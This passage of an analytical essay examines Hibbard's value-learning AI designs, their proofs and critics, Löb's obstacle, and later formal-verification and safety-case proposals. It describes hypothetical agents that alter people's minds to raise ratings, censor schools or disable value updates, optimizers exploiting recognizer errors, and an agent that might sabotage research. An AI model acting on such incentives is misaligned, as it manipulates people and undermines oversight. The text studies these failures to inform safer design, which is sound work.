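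The model can make random choices, so the same simulated man may give different answers. The agent averages his answers, weighted by probability, and leaves out conversations in which he does not answer in time. For example, if he rates a future 0.8 or 0.6, each with probability 0.45, and otherwise does not answer, his average rating is (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.6)/0.9 = 0.7. The book adds that parents or guardians answer for young children.

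The agent then combines the ratings of everyone on a list compiled by its designers. Hibbard compares the fixed range to the principle of "one person, one vote", because nobody can contribute more than 1 or less than 0. People who use the whole range still have more influence than people who do not. Suppose Ann rates a future 1 if her park has a fountain and 0 if it does not. Ben saves the lowest ratings for torture, so he rates a future 0.6 if he keeps his leg and 0.3 if he loses it. If the agent can provide either the fountain or Ben's leg, the fountain has the higher average rating, 0.65 to 0.3.

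### Freezing people's values

The acting agent could ask the people in each future it models how much they like living there. Hibbard saw that this would give the agent a reason to change people so that they gave higher ratings. He had withdrawn his 2001 design because of the same error.

Consider again the old man whose household robot can either cook for him and keep him company or operate on his brain.

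| Future | Rating by the man who lives in it | Rating by the man as he is now |
|---|---|---|
| The robot operates on him | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| The robot cooks and keeps him company | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two ratings in the last row are equal because the robot has not altered his values. A robot that uses the middle column operates on him, while one that uses the last column cooks dinner, because an operation can no longer change the standard the robot uses to judge the result.

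In Hibbard's design, people therefore rate every possible future by the values they hold when the acting agent starts. To get these ratings, the agent runs two copies of the model. One continues into the possible future, and the other stays in the present. The agent shows the future to the simulated person in the present copy as an interactive visualization, lets them explore it briefly and asks them to rate it.

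The list of people is frozen too, so the agent gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please.

Freezing still allows the agent to change people. If the old man is depressed and would welcome treatment, his present values favour a future where he gets it. But freezing protects him only if he can tell what has happened. His rating of 0.1 assumes that he learns about the operation during his visit. If he sees only a cheerful version of himself at dinner, he may rate that future higher than the honest one.

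### Favouring the worse off

An average treats a gain for a contented person the same as an equal gain for a miserable one. Hibbard therefore passed each rating through a function *f* before averaging, one that always rises but does so more slowly at higher ratings. He did not choose a particular function, but ln(1 + *x*) qualifies.

| Ratings of two people | Plain average | Average of ln(1 + *x*) |
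|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.438 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.412 |

The plain average is the same for both pairs, but with the weighting the agent prefers the more equal one.

The weighting is also supposed to protect minorities, and how well it does depends on the function. Suppose everyone's rating starts at 0.6. The agent can raise some people's ratings to 0.7 by ruining one other person's life, which lowers that person's rating to 0.

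| What the agent averages | Number of people who must gain before it ruins one life |
|---|---|
| The ratings themselves | 7 |
| ln(1 + *x*) | 8 |
| ln(1 + 20*x*) | 18 |

With ln(1 + *x*), the weighting saves the victim in only one more case than a plain average does. A steeper function does better, but for any function of this kind, enough small gains will outweigh one ruined life. Those gains could even come from others enjoying the victim's suffering. In his 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, Hibbard had suggested filtering out cruel wishes, but the design has no step that does this.

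*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers the strictest alternative, which follows Rawls and counts only the lowest rating. Hibbard rejected it partly because even the most progressive societies do not limit their help to the worst off. A single death could also fix the lowest rating at 0 permanently, as with his similar rule of 2005. He presented the weighted average as a compromise and likened it to progressive taxation. In 2019 he called the weighted average "a hack" but saw no good theoretical alternative.

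### Simulated people as judges

The agent considers far too many futures for real people to rate each one. Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that simulated people can rate them instead. He reasons that couples who have been together for many years can predict each other's tastes and finish each other's sentences, so a superhuman machine that had watched people for long enough should predict them at least as well.

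Couples learn to predict each other's preferences by living together, and they find out when they guess wrong. A wife may know what her husband will order at dinner but not whether he would want to live for a thousand years, and he may not know either. The simulated husband will still produce a number. Checking that number would require asking the real husband, and the design does not include this step.

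The evidence that people cannot state their values also raises doubts about the ratings. An accurate simulation of a person who invents reasons for their choices will invent them too. Asking for a number instead of a reason avoids part of this problem, but a passing influence can still affect the number. Hibbard expected such inconsistencies to cancel out over many people, but they will do so only if they are random and don't affect everyone in the same way. If the smell of bread makes most people more lenient, for example, averaging a billion ratings from simulated people who have just passed a bakery will not remove the bias.

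Hibbard also acknowledged that the simulated people only visualize a future rather than live in it. He thought an immersive visualization could reveal a lot about someone's health, freedom and happiness, and that people would at least give low ratings to catastrophes. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) suggests a similar method, in which people watch films of possible lives and say which they prefer. Hibbard prefers interactive visualizations, which let viewers look for what a film might leave out.

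A short visit is probably enough to tell famine from plenty. It is less reliable for judging a life that looks frightening from outside but that people get used to, or one that looks attractive but becomes dull after ten years. The acting agent makes such mistakes more likely to matter because it searches for the futures with the highest ratings, which will include some that are good and others whose faults do not show during a visit.

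### Whether extinction would always score badly

Hibbard could not prove that the acting agent would avoid all unintended behaviour, but he claimed that no unintended action would cause human extinction. Every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value, he reasoned, so the agent's utility function will too. He made the same claim about anything that a large majority abhors.

Hibbard had given an earlier version in his exchange with Muehlhauser, where he wrote that every reasonable person gives extinction the lowest value. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and cited the philosopher David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* and people who would accept a painless end to humanity to end suffering. Hibbard answered that a powerful AI could relieve suffering in other ways, and that natural selection does not produce creatures that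 generally want not to exist. But he softened "maximally" to "nearly maximal" (Muehlhauser and Hibbard).

People who agree with Benatar do little to weaken the claim. If one person in a hundred gives extinction a 1 and everyone else gives it a 0, its average is still only 0.01. Muehlhauser's better point was that many terrible futures include living people, such as those in which machines keep people in zoos, lobotomize them or replay a single wonderful experience forever. Hibbard's claim about what majorities abhor covers these cases, as long as the simulated visitors recognize what they are seeing.

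A low rating for extinction also does not stop the agent from risking it. Suppose people would rate life at 0.8 if the agent did nothing. The agent could permanently raise this to 0.9 with a plan that has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone at once. If extinction rates 0 and the agent uses plain averages, the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent goes ahead. With the ln(1 + *x*) weighting, it would still accept a risk of 8 per cent. It takes these risks because a scale from 0 to 1 cannot express how much worse extinction is than an ordinary disappointment. People could prevent this by rating every tolerable future very close to 1, but that would leave them little room to show which of those futures they prefer.

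### Updating values as people change

Values frozen at the start will eventually be out of date. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard asked whether the agent should periodically relearn people's values and add new people to its list, and he saw risks either way. By 2014 he had decided that it must. He asked whether anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today. Muehlhauser and Helm had likewise favored extrapolation partly because it would let moral progress continue after designers write values into a machine.

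Updating gives the agent a new incentive to prevent people from changing. Suppose parents today rate a future in which their children keep the family's religion at 0.8 and one in which the children leave it at 0.5. The agent uses the parents' values now but will adopt the children's in thirty years. It does better by today's ratings if the children never change their minds, so it has a reason to censor their schools and to disable the update. An agent that followed the 2012 formula literally would miss this, because it would plan as if its later actions will still serve today's ratings. A more capable agent whose model of the world included its own program could work it out.

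To deal with this, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the utility function three inputs: the history from which the agent learned its model, the point in time from which it takes human values, and the future it is rating. The 2012 design used the same history for both the model and the values. With separate inputs, the agent can rate the same stretch of history twice, using the values people held before it acted and the values they held afterwards.

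Hibbard used this in a new acting agent, which learns from its record how well its past actions turned out. It scores each action by the values people held just before it acted. Because those values change during the record, the agent learns to predict the results of a process that includes updates to them. Hibbard argued that it therefore has less reason to resist updates. Before letting it choose freely, its designers would force it to take various actions, such as improving its own hardware, so that it could learn how they affect its scores. But designers cannot safely let it learn about extinction this way, so it has to estimate how bad extinction would be by generalizing.

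An agent that keeps adopting people's latest values could again gain by altering people. Hibbard therefore added a filter that compares how people rate the same events before and after an action. If the operation on the old man raises his rating of his later life from 0.1 to 0.95, the filter gives the operation a value of 0. The strictest version does this for any rise, while looser versions allow rises that are offset by falls at other times.

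The comparison does not show whether the agent caused the change. If people like their lives better because they read a good novel, the filter may penalize whatever the agent was doing at the time. The comparison also uses everyone's combined ratings, so a fall in one person's rating can hide a rise in another's.

The filter can also block changes that people want. Suppose a depressed woman asks for treatment and rates the life she expects afterwards 0.6. After recovering, she rates the same life 0.7. If nobody else's ratings change, the strict filter counts her treatment as worthless. In 2019 Hibbard called it an interesting question how people today would value futures in which their values have changed. If the agent used frozen values, it could ask the simulated woman, and she would approve the treatment.

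## What learning gave up in provability

Hibbard proved that the modelling agent in his two-stage design behaves as intended, but he had no such proof for the acting agent. The other proposals have similar gaps. The table shows how far each proposal had got by the end of 2012 towards proving that the machine's goal is right, that the machine pursues it in the world, and that it keeps the goal when it rewrites itself.

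| Proposal | Is the goal right? | Does the machine pursue it in the world? | Does it survive self-modification? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized happiness (Hibbard, 2001–2008) | No proof | No proof | No proof | — |
| Value learners (Dewey, 2011) | No proof | Informal argument | Informal argument | The pool contains the right utility function, and the evidence rule picks it out |
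| Model-based utility functions (Hibbard, 2012) | No proof | Proof for one small example | Proof | For the example: an accurate model and a correct match. For survival: a constant discount, a program that the environment cannot read or change, and no change without a strict gain |
| Two-stage design, modelling agent (Hibbard, 2012) | No proof | Proof that it reports the best-scoring model and does nothing else | Does not arise | The history is complete before the agent reports |
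| Two-stage design, acting agent (Hibbard, 2012) | No proof | No proof | No proof | — |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky, 2004) | No proof | No proof | No proof | — |

All the proofs take the goal as given and concern its pursuit or survival. For example, when Hibbard proved that an agent can compute a model-based utility function, he assumed that the algorithm matching the designers' description to the learned model always halts. He did not assume that it finds the right match, so the proof also applies to an agent that mistakes John Smith's medical record for his health.

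Later results follow the same pattern. Everitt and Hutter's proof about reward tampering and Armstrong and colleagues' work on uninfluenceable learning both protect whatever source of values the designers chose, even a bad one.

Hibbard also noted that his proof about survival does not carry over to the two-stage design. The proof covers an agent that treats changing its utility function as one more action and evaluates that action with its current utility function. In the two-stage design, the acting agent's program would redefine the utility function from time to time, whether or not the change scored well under the current one. The theorem would be undesirable there anyway, because an agent that provably keeps its utility function will never adopt the values that people come to hold later.

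### What Yudkowsky meant by proof

In December 2002 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a Friendly AI design had to be stable "even given full self-modification". He explained why in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). A design that is safe only because the machine cannot modify itself is already flawed, he argued, even if the machine never modifies itself. He added that designers cannot count on monitoring a superintelligence against its will or on keeping control of its reward button. He accepted such precautions as extras, but thought the indispensable protection was a machine that does not want to hurt people.

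Yudkowsky modeled proofs of this kind of stability on the verification of computer chips. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors, so engineers prove the design correct beforehand. A draft of his chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes the method. A person chooses the next intermediate result, a complex program generates a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step. The person guides the search because there are too many possible proofs for a program to search through, but people overlook errors, so a program does the checking. If the checker is reliable, a proof with ten billion steps is as trustworthy as a short one.

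Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine both abilities when it rewrites its own code, and so keep its goals through many changes. He presented this as one possible approach and did not work it out.

Ordinary testing is inadequate because there are so many changes. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goal, independently of the others. The goal then has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a thousand changes, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million. Better testing lowers the risk of each change, but the risks still add up. A correct proof covering the whole series of changes would prevent this.

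No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program even multiplies correctly. Yudkowsky argued that this does not rule out predicting what a program more intelligent than its makers will do, because engineers choose designs they can understand. Similarly, civil engineers can design a bridge that will carry at least 30 tons without knowing what load every possible structure will bear.

This answer counts against trained neural networks, since nobody chooses their inner workings step by step. Yudkowsky compared the early researchers who expected such networks to become intelligent to alchemists, who were sure of the result they wanted but could not explain how it would happen.

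The comparison with chips is weakest in defining the goal. Multiplication has an exact definition, so engineers know what they have to prove. Yudkowsky himself warned of both technical failure and philosophical failure, in which the builders try to build the wrong thing. He gave the example of a programmer who builds an AI to establish communism in the belief that communism will make people happy. A proof that the AI will establish communism would not correct the programmer's mistake.

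### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how a goal could survive self-modification. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The problem, according to the wiki entry *Tiling agents*, is how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep its objective.

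Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't foresee which actions the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will first have proved each one to be good. To approve the successor, the agent therefore has to show, using only T, that for every relevant statement φ,

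if T proves φ, then φ is true.

The agent already believes whatever it can prove from T, but it cannot prove in general that whatever T proves is true, unless T's axioms are contradictory. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ itself. Let φ be the statement 0 = 1. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove the sentence for this φ, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. So an agent with consistent axioms has no general proof that its successor's reasoning is sound. It could still check the successor's actions one at a time, but that defeats the purpose of building a successor that can think of actions the agent cannot.

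An agent can trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. If the agent assumes, in addition to T, that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But each generation then has weaker axioms than the last, so an agent that starts with ten extra assumptions of this kind can have only ten generations of successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this loss, though they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They described their extension to agents that reason with probabilities as very crude.

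Hibbard avoids the obstacle in his proof about survival by assuming an agent that can calculate exactly how well every possible successor would perform. No real agent could do this for a successor much more capable than itself.

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by keeping a machine's basic learning procedure fixed while its knowledge grows. A solution to Löb's obstacle would matter for a machine that rewrote its own mind a million times, using each new version to judge the next. People trust their students and successors without formal proofs, but they do not rewrite their own minds in this way. The solution would show only that the machine's successors keep its original goal, whether that goal was good or bad.

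### No proof for a specified goal either

Nobody who wanted to specify a machine's goals had proved a specification correct. In the same 2002 message, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that, as far as he currently understood morality, "good" meant people getting what they want, however they choose to define it, but that he was not infallible and might change his mind. He then asked how Hibbard's design would recover if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. He was asking for a way to correct a mistaken goal, not for a proof that the goal was right.

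A proof that a machine is good needs a formal definition of "good", and the Institute did not have one, as Hibbard had complained in 2003. Its writers hoped to prove their machine safe but had not done so. By choosing learning, Hibbard and Dewey therefore gave up the aim of a proof rather than an existing one.

Learning a goal limits what designers can prove about it in advance. Designers who write a goal down can read it before they start the machine, so any proof that the machine pursues its goal is about a goal they have read. If the machine learns its goal, they can at most prove beforehand that the goal will fit the evidence, and many different goals may fit the same evidence. But they don't have to think of everything people value before the machine starts.

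### Hibbard's doubts about any guarantee

At the end of his paper on model-based utility functions, Hibbard wrote that nobody can guarantee that an agent will behave as expected. An agent has to run on something physical, and because the laws of physics are not settled, nobody can prove any constraint on its future behaviour. It may also make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting its implementation.

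An incomplete model of the hardware is enough to cause the kind of problem raised in the argument from physics. In 2014 researchers described Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. An attacker can use this to alter data that the program has no permission to touch. An ordinary proof that software is correct would not rule this out, because it assumes that memory keeps its contents. Engineers could include the chip's electrical behaviour in their model and prove which patterns of access are dangerous, but they would first have to know that the effect exists.

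Hibbard's argument shows that a proof about a program cannot by itself guarantee what a machine will do. But the argument applies to bridges and chips as much as to AI, so it is a poor reason to do without proofs. A proof that a chip multiplies correctly is worth having even though the chip may overheat.

Proofs can also contain errors. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that this limits how confident any proof can make us. It opens with a programmer's warning about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Suppose a safety proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and a machine with a faulty proof has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster. The risk of disaster is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if the theorem rules disaster out. Yudkowsky's simple checker would make errors in the proof's steps much rarer, but it could not check whether people had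 proved the theorem they needed.

### Whether machines can learn human values

Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed these questions in letters between April and July 2012. They agreed that AGI posed an existential risk but disagreed about which part of the problem was hardest.

Hibbard thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic about learning. People are good at learning the values of those they have been close to for a long time, so he expected machines much more intelligent than people to be able to do the same. He wrote that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would also be intelligent enough to learn human values.

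Muehlhauser generally agreed, assuming "learn human values" was a coherent request, but replied that being able to do something does not imply wanting to do it. He claimed that billions of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to cause human extinction. He wrote that getting the first superintelligence to learn and serve human values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. A reader of the exchange added that a hostile machine might learn human values to manipulate people.

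Hibbard's claim about intelligence does not answer this objection, but his two-stage design at least addresses it by making the learned values part of the acting agent's utility function. If the transfer worked, the machine would have the motive that Muehlhauser found missing.

Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could specify such a transfer, because it raised philosophical questions, such as what counts as a human, and philosophers had left most of their questions unsolved after 2,500 years. He did not know exactly what he meant by words like "human", so he could not encode their meaning in a utility function. Hibbard accepted that no method is perfect, because people's values are inconsistent and can be combined in more than one way. But he thought a range of methods would be adequate, and that the question was how narrow a target designers had to hit to avoid extinction.

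To show how a plausible instruction can go wrong, Muehlhauser cited *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story about machines whose directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Hibbard replied that the directive was written for the sake of the story and was as ambiguous as Asimov's laws. He wrote that people value liberty and that the machines in the story do not respect it. This is a reasonable defence of learning, because the author of a short rule may leave out freedom, whereas a machine that studied people would have evidence of how much they value it.

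When Muehlhauser asked Hibbard why he was not more worried about the technical problem, Hibbard attributed it to their different intuitions. He said he had no proof of a solution and would publish one if he did. He was more afraid that an AI would accurately learn the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominate everyone else for those owners' benefit. A proof that the machine worked as its builders intended would not protect against that.

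### Proof and statistical evidence

Designers who cannot prove that a machine has learned the right goal can still test it. Suppose they show a recognizer *n* situations, chosen at random, and it judges all of them correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 correct judgements, the designers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.03 per cent.

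A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, whereas this kind of statistical guarantee covers only the average over many cases from the same source as the test cases. Suppose the recognizer is right about every person but mistakes every lifelike doll for a person. If one in a million cases is a doll, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting through the test without an error. If somebody then makes so many dolls that they become half of all cases, its error rate rises to 50 per cent, although the recognizer has not changed.

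A machine that acts on a recognizer's judgements may cause such a change itself. Suppose the recognizer misjudges exactly 3 options in 10,000, and each of these is a bad option that it scores above every good one. A machine that takes an option at random gets a bad one 0.03 per cent of the time. A machine that compares 10,000 random options and takes the one with the highest score gets a bad one 95 per cent of the time, because

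1 − 0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.95.

A proof can also fail if a change in the world breaks one of its assumptions. But those assumptions are explicit, so people can watch for such changes. Testing on random cases does not show which changes would matter.

### Formal guarantees since 2023

Recent proposals do not require anyone to understand how an AI system works. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, suggests requiring even an inscrutable system to prove that each action it recommends is safe. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but cheap, reliable hardware is enough to check it, and a valid proof holds even if the system that produced it has bad goals. The paper sets this high standard because malicious AGIs will very probably find and exploit a weakness wherever no proof of safety exists.

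*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a research programme along these lines. It proposes building a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that, according to the model, the system meets the specification.

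Somebody still has to write the specification or have a machine learn it. This is manageable for a narrow task, such as keeping a power grid's voltage within set limits. Forbidding particular harms is also easier than stating everything people want. But for a machine with as much influence as Hibbard imagined, a list of forbidden harms could leave out as much as a list of values.

Critics of the programme also doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply only to models of the world, and that models of complicated things such as human bodies are far too crude for strong guarantees. This is a practical version of Hibbard's argument from physics. The certificate could give a probability of harm instead of ruling harm out, but that probability would be only as reliable as the model.

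Other researchers work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Developers would train the agent to be honest by having it debate, and would keep training it while it worked. The argument depends partly on the claims that this further training keeps the agent honest and that its work can tolerate some errors. These conditions address the weakness of statistical guarantees in a changing world, but they would not hold for a superintelligence that nobody could retrain and whose first serious error might be fatal.

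Researchers who build self-modifying programs have largely replaced proofs with tests. Schmidhuber, who designed the proof-based Gödel machine, also co-wrote *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which approximates it without proofs and applies the approximation to coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems favoured the versions that scored best on programming tests. Wang and colleagues found that these scores do not match a version's potential for further self-improvement, and proposed a measure inspired by the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. This measure may be a better way to choose which version to develop, but it is not evidence that the descendants have kept the original agent's goals.

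*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a forum post about the Singularity Institute, expected research to favour whatever works soonest and argued that developers who ignored friendliness would probably build AGI before anyone finished a provably friendly design. The post still defended work on such a design, even if it was very unlikely to succeed. But it urged the Institute to prepare for those developers finishing first by sharing its theoretical insights with them, since they might be better placed to make their own systems safe.
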